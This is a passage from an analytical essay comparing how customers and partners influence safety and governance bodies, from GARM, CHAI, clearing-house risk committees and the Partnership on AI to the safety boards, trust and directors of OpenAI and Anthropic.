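The researchers' finding came in the middle of GARM's last week. X, formerly Twitter, sued the WFA on the Tuesday over what it called an illegal boycott, and on the Thursday the WFA announced that it was closing GARM. A notice on the WFA's *GARM Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* (2022) gives the date as 8 August 2024.

X alleged that advertisers used GARM to coordinate a withdrawal from the platform after X changed its content restrictions under its new owner, Elon Musk. A federal judge, Jane Boyle, dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She ruled that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her view that the only harm X asserted was that its customers "collectively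 chose X's competitors over X".

X appealed. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* summarises a brief that supports neither side but criticises the judge's reasoning. The institute thinks she merged two separate questions, whether the alleged boycott reduced competition and, assuming it did, whether the plaintiff's loss resulted from that reduction. The second is known as antitrust injury. The institute thinks X meets that requirement, because a boycott by buyers with enough joint power would directly cause a seller to lose sales. It takes no position on whether the boycott reduced competition.

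The WFA and X settled in July 2026. They said the agreement "resets the relationship between the two organizations" (TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott*, 2026). The US Justice Department then backed X's appeal against ten advertisers (MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal of X's suit (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

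An advertiser acting on its own may leave a platform for almost any reason. Advertisers have far more influence when they leave together, but they also risk a conspiracy claim, which can do damage before a court decides whether it is sound. GARM closed two days after X sued and more than 19 months before the judge ruled in the advertisers' favour. An industry body that relies on its customers' joint buying power therefore needs legal advice, and enough money to defend itself, from the start.

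### Hospitals that buy tools and also build them

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) began in 2021 and relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* puts its membership at more than 3,000. In a slide presentation, CHAI reported that 75% of its members described themselves as industry. CHAI listed the insurer UnitedHealth and the pharmacy and insurance group CVS among these members, so the label covers more than companies that sell AI.

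Much of what outsiders know about CHAI's plans comes from Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The article relies partly on anonymous executives, and its reporter accepted a job at a healthcare AI company after starting the story, though that company was not a source. According to the article, the founding health systems Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, and some startups had agreed to share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee.

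CHAI's best-known idea was a national network of "assurance laboratories", which its leaders proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* in late 2023. Independent assessors would test AI tools against agreed standards before hospitals used them. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, later spoke of about 30 laboratories spread across the country, so that tests would reflect different kinds of patients. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* described the network as "diverse and independent".

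The independence was hard to arrange because the organisations best able to test medical AI already had a stake in it. John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and was president of Mayo Clinic Platform, expected major universities to host many of the laboratories, but universities also develop AI tools, alone or with technology companies. Reader (2024) quotes Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who objected that several proposed reviewers ran their own AI incubators and might be judging their competitors' products. Her firm invests in startups, so it had its own interest in keeping large hospitals from controlling access to the market.

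Republican members of Congress made similar objections:

- At a hearing in May 2024, Mariannette Miller-Meeks said organisations such as CHAI did not "pass the smell test" and saw signs of attempted regulatory capture, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.
- In June 2024, lawmakers warned the FDA against handing its responsibilities to organisations that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance.
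- In a letter to the health department, lawmakers said they were particularly troubled by the prospect of laboratories that charged fees, and suggested that these would have a significant conflict of interest (Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*).

Two federal health officials sat on CHAI's board without a vote until July 2024. The arrangement still caused problems for CHAI after the change of government. In an October 2025 article, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, called CHAI "quasi-regulatory" and said its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial guidance. O'Neill also called it a potential cartel that could pressure startups into joining. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, left CHAI after the dispute became public.

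Anderson replied that people had mistaken an effort to build trust through transparency for an attempt to be a regulator or gatekeeper, and that CHAI had met officials at the government's request. This reply addresses the charge that CHAI was seizing public power better than the conflict-of-interest objection. About 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024 and were still asking how the laboratories would disclose conflicts, who would pay for tests and how poorer hospitals would see the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

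The critics made most of their objections before any laboratory had tested anything, so they had identified a risk of capture but not a case of it. They were also more concerned with fair competition and public accountability than with patients, although a laboratory that passed its own hospital's faulty tool would harm patients as well as rival startups.

### Why CHAI dropped the laboratories

The plan collapsed in early 2025, and Anderson now calls it a mistake. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing tools before buying them, but they cared more about monitoring the tools already in use. One well-resourced hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

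CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025, and even then Anderson told members that the laboratories were "not dead". This may explain why Becker's Hospital Review reported that CHAI had established two of them. One of CHAI's partnerships, with the technology company BeekeeperAI, resembles the original idea. BeekeeperAI tests heart failure algorithms from different vendors on patient data from two medical schools. Most of CHAI's other new partners sell software that helps hospitals manage their AI tools.

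The new direction suits the hospitals on CHAI's membership list, especially the large ones with many tools to manage. It may also protect patients, because a model that passed every test before purchase can become less accurate as a hospital's patients or equipment change. Small clinics will probably lose out, since they can rarely test a tool themselves and would have gained most from published results. There is no sign that the large hospitals intended this. CHAI's leaders asked members what they needed, and a member with dozens of AI tools has different needs from a clinic considering its first.

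The partner scheme raises a new conflict of interest, because CHAI vets the companies and recommends them to its members. If any of the startups that share revenue with CHAI are also partners, CHAI earns more when hospitals follow its recommendations. The terms of the revenue-sharing agreements are not public. In February 2026 CHAI told its partners to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI, which at least weakens the impression of official approval.

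CHAI has since taken on more subjects. In July 2026 it launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and introduce generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). In August it set up a group to write guidance on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In December, Anderson argued that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026), which is the kind of proof the laboratories would have supplied.

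### Why a clearing house's customers care about its safety

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade. If a grain company agrees to buy wheat from a farmer at a fixed price in six months, each runs the risk that the other will fail to pay or deliver. The clearing house takes on that risk by becoming the buyer to the farmer and the seller to the grain company. It deals directly only with its clearing members, which are mostly banks and brokers. Everyone else trades as a client of a clearing member.

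Clearing members hand over collateral, called margin, and usually contribute to a shared fund. Suppose a member collapses and leaves a loss of $100 million. Its margin might cover $70 million and its own share of the fund another $10 million. The clearing house might then pay $5 million from its own capital, leaving $15 million for the other members' contributions to cover. These members pay for the service and also bear losses when the clearing house misjudges a risk.

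Clients of clearing members are usually less exposed. The Options Clearing Corporation, a US clearing house, said in its comments on the American rule that they do not directly share such losses. But their collateral may be at risk, and a failure can disrupt their trades. At some clearing houses, clients also share losses, according to an association of asset managers.

This gives clearing members and clients a reason to want a sound clearing house, though not a perfectly safe one. Higher margin makes a collapse less likely but ties up their money every day. If a clearing house's failure started a financial crisis, much of the harm would fall on people who never traded through it. Members and clients could therefore agree on margin that is too low to protect the public, just as a company and its customer can agree on loose safeguards.

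### What the European and American rules require

In the European Union, Article 28 of the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires every clearing house to have a risk committee. ESMA's *Article 28 Risk Committee*, published by the EU's markets regulator, gives the text. The procedure works as follows:

1. The clearing house appoints representatives of its clearing members, representatives of their clients and independent members of its own board. No group may have a majority, and an independent board member takes the chair.
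2. The committee advises the board on anything that may affect risk, such as a major change to the risk model, the procedure after a default or a new class of product. Management may not directly influence the advice.
3. If the chair decides that a member has a conflict of interest on a particular matter, that member may not vote on it.
4. If the board rejects the advice, it must promptly tell the committee and the regulators, and explain why. Any committee member may also go to the national regulator about advice the board has not followed.

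LME Clear, the London Metal Exchange's clearing house, follows the British version of the law. LME's *Executive and Board Committees* allows two or three independent directors, two to four clients and two to seven clearing members. A full committee of 14 would have seven clearing members, four clients and three independent directors, so clearing members would have half the votes but not a majority. The rule stops any one group from dominating the others, but the two customer groups, clearing members and clients, would together have 11 votes and could agree on something that suited them both.

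EMIR's definition of an independent board member has a similar gap. Better Regulation's *CCP Question 14* (2013) quotes it as excluding anyone who, in the past five years, has had a relationship that raises a conflict of interest regarding the clearing house or its controlling shareholders, management or clearing members, but the list does not mention clients. A former employee of a large client might count as independent, unless the old job raised a conflict regarding the clearing house itself.

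The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), issued the American rule in July 2023. The rule, *Governance Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2023), gave clearing houses a year to comply. It uses the same general method as Article 28 but leaves more to the clearing house's discretion.

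| | EU, Article 28 | US, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customer seats | Clearing members and clients, no set number | At least two clearing members and, where there are any, two of their customers |
| Limit on any one group | No majority | None |
| Chair | Independent board member | Clearing house decides |
| Conflicts of interest | Chair can stop a member from voting | Policies must help members give independent advice based on risk |
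| Rejected advice | Board explains its decision to the committee and regulators | Board responds to the substance and records its response |
| Replacing members | Clearing house decides | Regular rotation, no set interval |

American clearing houses must also consult a larger working group of market participants at least twice a year. The rule exempts clearing houses that require traders to put up their full potential loss before trading, because this removes the credit risk that the committees mostly discuss.

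### Can a board tell good advice from self-interest?

The exchange group CME asked the CFTC to require boards to respond only to advice about risk, and not to advice that served a member's commercial interests. The CFTC agreed that members should put the clearing house's safety first, but refused the request because it thought a board could not reliably tell why someone was offering an opinion. A bank that asks for lower margin may think the current level is excessive, or may want to save money. The board must therefore answer every substantive point on its merits and say so if it thinks a member is wrong.

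This is a practical way to handle biased advisers, because the board does not need to know their motives and a regulator can later compare the advice with the board's response. It works only when the board can check the advisers' argument. A clearing house has its own staff and models for that, but an ethics council that relies on a police chief to describe life on patrol may be unable to check the chief's account.

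Several clearing houses argued against reserving any seats for customers. Cboe Clear Digital thought clearing members understood risk better than customers did. The Options Clearing Corporation feared that customers would put their commercial interests first, since they do not directly share losses. Nodal Clear argued that a broker with doubts about a new product might keep quiet in front of a client who wants to trade it, in case the client moves to another broker. The committee's advice would then be weaker even if the client said nothing.

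The CFTC decided that the benefits outweighed these costs because customers have money at stake and see risks differently from clearing members. It added that, in its experience, committee members commonly gave effective advice aimed at the clearing house's safety. However, the CFTC was justifying its own rule, and it gave no data on how often committees had changed a decision or prevented a loss.

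The clearing house also largely controls the agenda. The American rule requires consultation on matters that could "materially affect" its risk, but each clearing house writes its own policy on what that means. The CFTC considered requiring consultation on every new product. Most commenters opposed the idea, and several pointed out that many new contracts are nearly identical to old ones. The CFTC chose to require consultation only on new products that could materially change the risk. A clearing house that wanted to avoid an argument could try to describe a risky product as a small variation on an existing one.

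The CFTC requires clearing houses to keep minutes of every committee meeting, but decided against making them publish even a summary because the discussions may involve sensitive information. As with FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, a public regulator can review what happens in private, whereas no outsider could do so for Axon's council.

### Developers, corporate users and civil society

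No regulator backs the Partnership on AI. Technology companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set it up in September 2016 to bring industry and civil society together. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

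That month one of those groups, the digital rights organisation Access Now, resigned after about a year. It wrote in its letter that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

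The Partnership had published educational material on face recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Its members disagreed sharply. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. A body that seeks consensus among such members will probably say little, even if most of them want it to say something. Civil society groups had a majority, but it was of little use because there was no vote.

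Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. She said companies had made some incremental changes, but would not name the companies involved in the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency. On face recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect. It had taken a firm position on other issues, for example against using algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

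Access Now complained about developers, and neither side mentioned companies that only use AI. The Partnership rarely discloses which members contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members that only use AI supported the developers or the rights groups, or stayed out of the argument.

Corporate users now have a clearer role. The Partnership on AI announced a European Steering Committee whose 18 members included people from Mastercard, JP Morgan Chase and the company that runs most IKEA shops, alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and several civil society groups. The committee advises on strategy, and its subjects include how companies should apply the EU's code of practice for AI. A member from the law firm A&O Shearman described the seat as "critical for advising clients on cross-border compliance". This is an openly commercial reason for joining, but it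 does not mean the firm's advice will be poor.

The Partnership has also created the SAIGE Council, a group of outside experts meant to help its work meet "the highest standards of independence and rigor". Most of the 13 founding members listed by the Partnership on AI are academics. Three work for the AI companies OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they are unlikely to dominate a group of that size. The choice of chair matters more, because Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's own chief executive, runs the meetings of a council that is supposed to keep the Partnership independent, whereas EMIR does not let a clearing house's management chair the comparable committee.

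### Do the outcomes follow the harm?

If the "who bears the harm" test is right, customers are likely to press hardest for safeguards in clearing houses, where a failure costs them money, and least on face recognition, where the harm falls mainly on people outside the Partnership's member companies. Advertisers and hospitals would then be likely to protect other people mainly when doing so also protects themselves.

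The best support comes from the letters that the CFTC received before it made its rule. The customers' side wanted more oversight than the clearing houses did. The asset managers' association asked for three customer seats instead of two and for meetings at least every quarter. The investment company BlackRock wanted minutes, and wanted boards to respond to the substance of the committee's advice. But BlackRock agreed with the clearing houses that new products should not automatically go to the committee, which suggests that customers who bear some of the losses still want new things to trade.

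GARM also fits the test, since advertisers obtained common definitions for the problem that embarrassed them and left users' other problems to the platforms. The boycott fits less well, because companies paused their spending at the request of civil rights groups, over harm that fell mostly on users. They may have done so to protect their own reputations, in which case outsiders had found a way to make the platforms' customers share the harm.

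CHAI and the Partnership on AI are harder to interpret. Hospitals' interests could explain why CHAI moved from testing to monitoring, but so could the unresolved questions about money and conflicts. The developers' own sales are enough to explain the Partnership's silence on face recognition, whatever its corporate users thought.

Four cases cannot prove the pattern, particularly when they were easy to choose because the customers' interests are so visible. The bodies also differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. For example, the law requires a board to respond to advice only from the clearing house committees, so these committees might be the most effective even if their customers bore no losses.

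A comparison within one body would be more convincing. Clients on a clearing house committee advise both on the protection of their own collateral, where caution helps them, and on margin levels, where caution costs them money. If they are consistently stricter about collateral, a likely reason is that they would bear the harm themselves. The minutes that American clearing houses must now keep could show whether this happens, but only regulators and the clearing houses have access to them.

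## Customers and partners in the safety bodies of OpenAI and Anthropic

A clearing house's members lose money when it fails, so they have reason to care about most of its risks. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models), share fewer of the risks these companies create. A bank that builds a help desk on the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT will suffer if the help desk gives account holders wrong answers. If a criminal uses the same models to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, and the bank may never hear about it. By the "who bears the harm" test, customers and partners can be expected to push both labs much harder for reliable models than for protection against misuse by strangers.

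### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into products such as Bing. The two companies also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft therefore helped judge whether models were safe to release while it was preparing to sell them.

In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users did not know they were trying an unreleased model. Windows Central also reports an allegation that OpenAI's chief executive,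 Sam Altman, did not share information about the test, and says that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

If the New Yorker's account is right, Microsoft ran Bing and could start the test without winning an argument on the board, much as Axon could announce a drone without asking its ethics board. A cap on Microsoft's votes would not have helped, but a contract that let OpenAI cut off a model after an unapproved release might have, if OpenAI had been willing to use it against a large investor.

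Microsoft also seems to have been in more of a hurry than OpenAI. Both companies stood to gain from GPT-4's success, but Microsoft had its own reason to move early because Bing was far behind Google in search. OpenAI would have shared the blame if the test had gone badly. So the two companies' interests differed enough for a joint board to be useful, provided that Microsoft had to wait for the board's decision.

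### OpenAI's safety committee and the companies its directors run

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the company's board of directors. Its powers have grown since 2024, and the company's executives have left the committee.

| Date | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, plus senior staff | Makes recommendations to the full board |
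| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone | Supervises safety evaluations and can delay launches |
| November 2025 | Kolter and three others | Keeps its existing powers under an agreement with California |

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, it gave the members 90 days to make recommendations on safety and security. The OpenAI employees on it included the chief scientist and the head of security. Bajwa and Sriram reported for Reuters that two leaders of OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control had left earlier that month, and that the company had disbanded their team. They also quoted an investment analyst, Gil Luria, who thought the committee "should help streamline product development while maintaining accountability".

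Altman left in September 2024, when the committee gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Fortune (2024). Kolter, the new chair, leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Nakasone is a retired US Army general and Seligman was Sony's general counsel.

D'Angelo is the member with a clear commercial tie to OpenAI. He runs the question-and-answer company Quora, which is both a customer and a partner of OpenAI because its app Poe sells access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI.

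Taylor chairs OpenAI's main board and chaired the committee for its first few months. He also runs Sierra, a start-up that sells AI agents for customer service, and companies of that kind depend on models from labs such as OpenAI. In the summer of 2024, two of the directors leading the committee therefore ran businesses that gain when better models arrive sooner.

D'Angelo's commercial interest is not clear-cut. An early OpenAI launch gives Poe something new to sell, but Poe also sells rival models, so it still has products to offer if OpenAI delays. ChatGPT also competes with Poe for subscribers. The FDA voting data suggest that advisers with ties to several companies lean less towards any one of them. D'Angelo was also one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, which one would not expect from a customer beholden to OpenAI.

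His vote matters a lot on a committee of four. Suppose the committee decides by simple majority and a launch goes ahead unless it votes for a delay. Three members would have to agree on a delay, so a member who opposed it could block it with one ally. If every launch needed the committee's approval, two members with doubts could stop it. The default outcome when a vote fails would matter as much here as it does in Romer and Rosenthal's school budget votes.

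Quora's Poe resells AI models, and almost every major model is a potential product for it, so a strict recusal rule would keep D'Angelo out of the committee's main work. A narrow rule covering only OpenAI's contracts with Quora would still let him vote on when Quora gets its next model. The committee's published membership and powers do not show which kind of rule applies to him, or whether he has ever recused himself.

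The position of the chair, Kolter, is clearer. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation technically controls the corporation. In an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the non-profit's board but not on the company's, though he would have "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions.

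That arrangement lets the chair observe the business without owing it a director's duties, but it may not let the committee control its agenda. OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee oversees major model releases, while a Safety Advisory Group inside the company evaluates the risks and advises management. Much of what the committee knows about a new model probably comes from OpenAI's employees. A customer on the committee might add to that knowledge, since Quora's engineers see how OpenAI's models behave outside the lab.

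### A council of former officials

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. It had 11 members, and C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches National Security Advisory Council* names five:

- Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, both former senators
- David S. Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA
- Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary
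- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who used to run the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons

The council has close ties to a customer, but these members do not hold customer seats, because they had left the departments that buy Anthropic's products and could not sign a contract or promise an order. Like the former police chief on Axon's board, they may still think like buyers, and they know the people who now make the purchases.

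The council also has an openly commercial role. According to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, the council is meant to help the United States and closely allied democracies keep a lasting technological advantage, and its tasks include identifying and developing "high-impact applications". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the announcement as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market.

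A body that exists partly to find uses for a product is more like a customer advisory board than an ethics council, so finding such uses is not capture. The concern would be that Anthropic might treat the council's approval of a military or intelligence use as a safety review. Former officials are well placed to judge whether a tool would help an analyst, but they are less obviously the right people to speak for those whose messages the analyst reads.

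Government buyers had already obtained changes to the product by then. Anthropic sells US national security customers a set of models called Claude Gov, which it says "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This need not make anyone less safe, since an analyst with clearance may need to discuss secret documents that a chatbot should refuse to discuss with a stranger. But Anthropic did adjust its models' refusals to suit a class of buyers, and it did so through ordinary product development.

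### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust's rules cover

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and its main protection against commercial pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder business, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

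Anthropic's rules for its trustees deal mainly with their financial interest in the company. When the former central banker Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees own none of its shares, get none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company", which gives Anthropic some influence over the choice.

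A ban on owning shares removes a trustee's most direct reason to want higher sales, but it does not apply to the trustee's employer, which might buy Claude or receive a donation from Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, R&D World listed three trustees, from the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the Center for a New American Security and the Carnegie Endowment. Nothing suggests that these organisations' dealings with Anthropic affected a decision. The Trust's governing agreement might cover such ties, but it was not public on 7 October 2026 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the Trust later that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

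Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as an opaque body that can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if the Trust acts mostly through the directors it elects. Anthropic must warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes that this gives the Trust time to have its directors object.

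Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Many of them own shares, so they have a good deal of money at stake, unlike the financially disinterested trustees. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, since its members' strength is in running institutions.

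### The drug company chief on Anthropic's board

The trustees choose directors, who do not have to meet the trustees' standard. The table shows the board as loops described it in early October 2026.

| Director | Elected by | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Chief executive and president of Anthropic |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | Fills the investors' seat |
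| Reed Hastings | The Trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust, by loops's inference | Former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Vacant | The Trust | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, left in May |

Narasimhan, who joined in April 2026, is the closest to a current customer. Anthropic says it is working with nine of the ten largest drug companies, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). Novartis usually ranks among the ten, so it is probably one of the nine. But Anthropic mentioned no business with Novartis when it announced the appointment, and "working with" could equally mean a research project or a large contract.

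Daniela Amodei said she chose him for his experience bringing more than 35 new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is a strong qualification for a safety role, because drug company executives have to hold back products for years while they gather evidence, and few software executives have done that.

The possible conflict of interest concerns biology. An AI model that can help design a medicine may also help someone make a toxin, so developers block some requests about dangerous organisms and chemicals. Strict filters also block legitimate researchers. A drug company would notice when the model wrongly refused its questions, but the harm from answering a dangerous question would fall mostly on the public. A director from that industry could give Anthropic excellent information about wrongful refusals and still underrate the risk of dangerous answers. No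 source suggests that Narasimhan has argued for looser filters, and he has spent much of his career on public health.

loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest but offers no evidence. If that is right, his departure could show how Anthropic handles such conflicts, since this one ended with the director leaving rather than recusing himself from particular decisions. The Trust had still not filled the seat five months later.

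Formal tests of independence may reveal little about ties to customers and partners. The Trust's members are independent because they own no shares, but that does not make the people they appoint independent of Anthropic's customers. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has its own independence test for directors, but Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements.

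### Partners with money and no votes

Anthropic has given its largest partners less say over its board than OpenAI gave Microsoft over its safety reviews. These partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no votes except where the law requires them. A Class N share generally gains a vote when the partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

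Anthropic nevertheless has large commercial ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three resell its models, and it owes them a total of at least $269 billion for computing power, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than eight years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, although Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast.

One term in these agreements could make caution costly for Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic were close to a target and its staff wanted to hold back a new model for three months to finish testing it, the company would lose sales and perhaps some of the funding. It would face this pressure even if Google said nothing and cast no vote. Funders often set such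 targets for ordinary reasons, and there is no sign that these have affected a safety decision.

Google bought about $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's November offering. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the purchase reduced the conditional financing Anthropic could still request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion. This probably weakened Google's ability to use that financing to pressure Anthropic, but it also made Google a larger owner. The chip company Broadcom, which sells Anthropic equipment and offers it loans to buy that equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares at the same time. Broadcom needs Anthropic to keep earning money so that it can repay any loans and order more equipment.

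Not all of these interests favour speed. Google develops its own frontier models, so a delay at Anthropic could win it customers while reducing the value of its stake in Anthropic. Microsoft sells models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and may not mind much which of them its clients use. An AI company has more to fear from a single dominant partner than from any one of three rivals competing to sell its models.

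### The Defense Department's demands

In the clearest case of a customer pressing a lab for looser limits, the customer had no seat on the lab's safety bodies. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two government supply-chain laws.

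Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said it did not intend to use Claude unlawfully, and argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

Both positions have some force. An elected government can claim to speak for the public, which Quora and Novartis cannot, and a general cannot easily plan operations that a contractor might veto. But the people under surveillance may have had no say in the policy, and laws written before such AI existed may permit things that few voters would accept. Axon's ethics board addressed the same objection by refusing to treat a police force's wishes as the community's.

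Anthropic challenged the sanctions in court. In March a federal judge in California blocked one of them, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other while it considered the case. Anthropic's relations with the administration still worried investors in the autumn, when *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) identified "Trump risk" as a main feature of the company's share filing.

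The dispute fits the "who bears the harm" test fairly well. The customer wanted freedom in the two areas where other people would suffer most from a mistake or an abuse. Autonomous weapons are a mixed case, because an unreliable one could also kill the customer's own soldiers. The dispute also shows the limits of having friendly advisers, since it happened only months after Anthropic recruited a former acting defence secretary to its council.

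The case is a poor guide to ordinary customers, however. Most customers can only threaten to take their business elsewhere. The Defense Department could also use legal powers to discourage others from dealing with the supplier, which no company on an advisory board can do. A lab that resists such pressure in public might still quietly give in to a simple request from a large client.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

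In late 2026 both labs let in outsiders who test models rather than buy or sell them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask to delay publication. These evaluators can check a company's account against the company's data, which a police chief or a drug executive on a board usually cannot do. But they cannot stop a launch, and they depend on the lab for continued access, much as Axon's board did.

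### Where the influence shows

The table separates evidence that a customer or partner affected something from evidence that it merely had a tie.

| Body or relationship | Customer or partner tie | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft shared the board | A reported test in India without the board's clearance |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | D'Angelo runs Quora, which resells OpenAI's models | None, only the tie |
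| Anthropic's public sector council | Former officials of government customers | None, only closeness to a buyer |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees may not own shares, but their employers could be customers | None |
| Anthropic's board of directors | Narasimhan runs Novartis, probably a customer | None, and the tie itself is unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's cloud partners | Resale, loans, shares and revenue targets | None on safety, though the terms could reward speed |
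| US government | Buys Claude and can impose sanctions | Models that refuse less, and open pressure over two banned uses |

In every row with evidence of influence, the customer or partner acted outside the body's meetings. Microsoft ran its own test, and the US government used its buying power and then its legal powers. Axon's police customers may also have acted outside meetings.

The pattern may partly reflect what outsiders can see. A lawsuit or an unauthorised launch leaves witnesses and documents, but a director who persuades three colleagues to delay a test leaves at most a line in confidential minutes. D'Angelo and Narasimhan could each have made their lab safer or less safe without outsiders knowing. If the labs listed the decisions from which each director had withdrawn, with reasons, they would reveal few trade secrets and would at least show whether either lab treats a customer's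 interest as a conflict.

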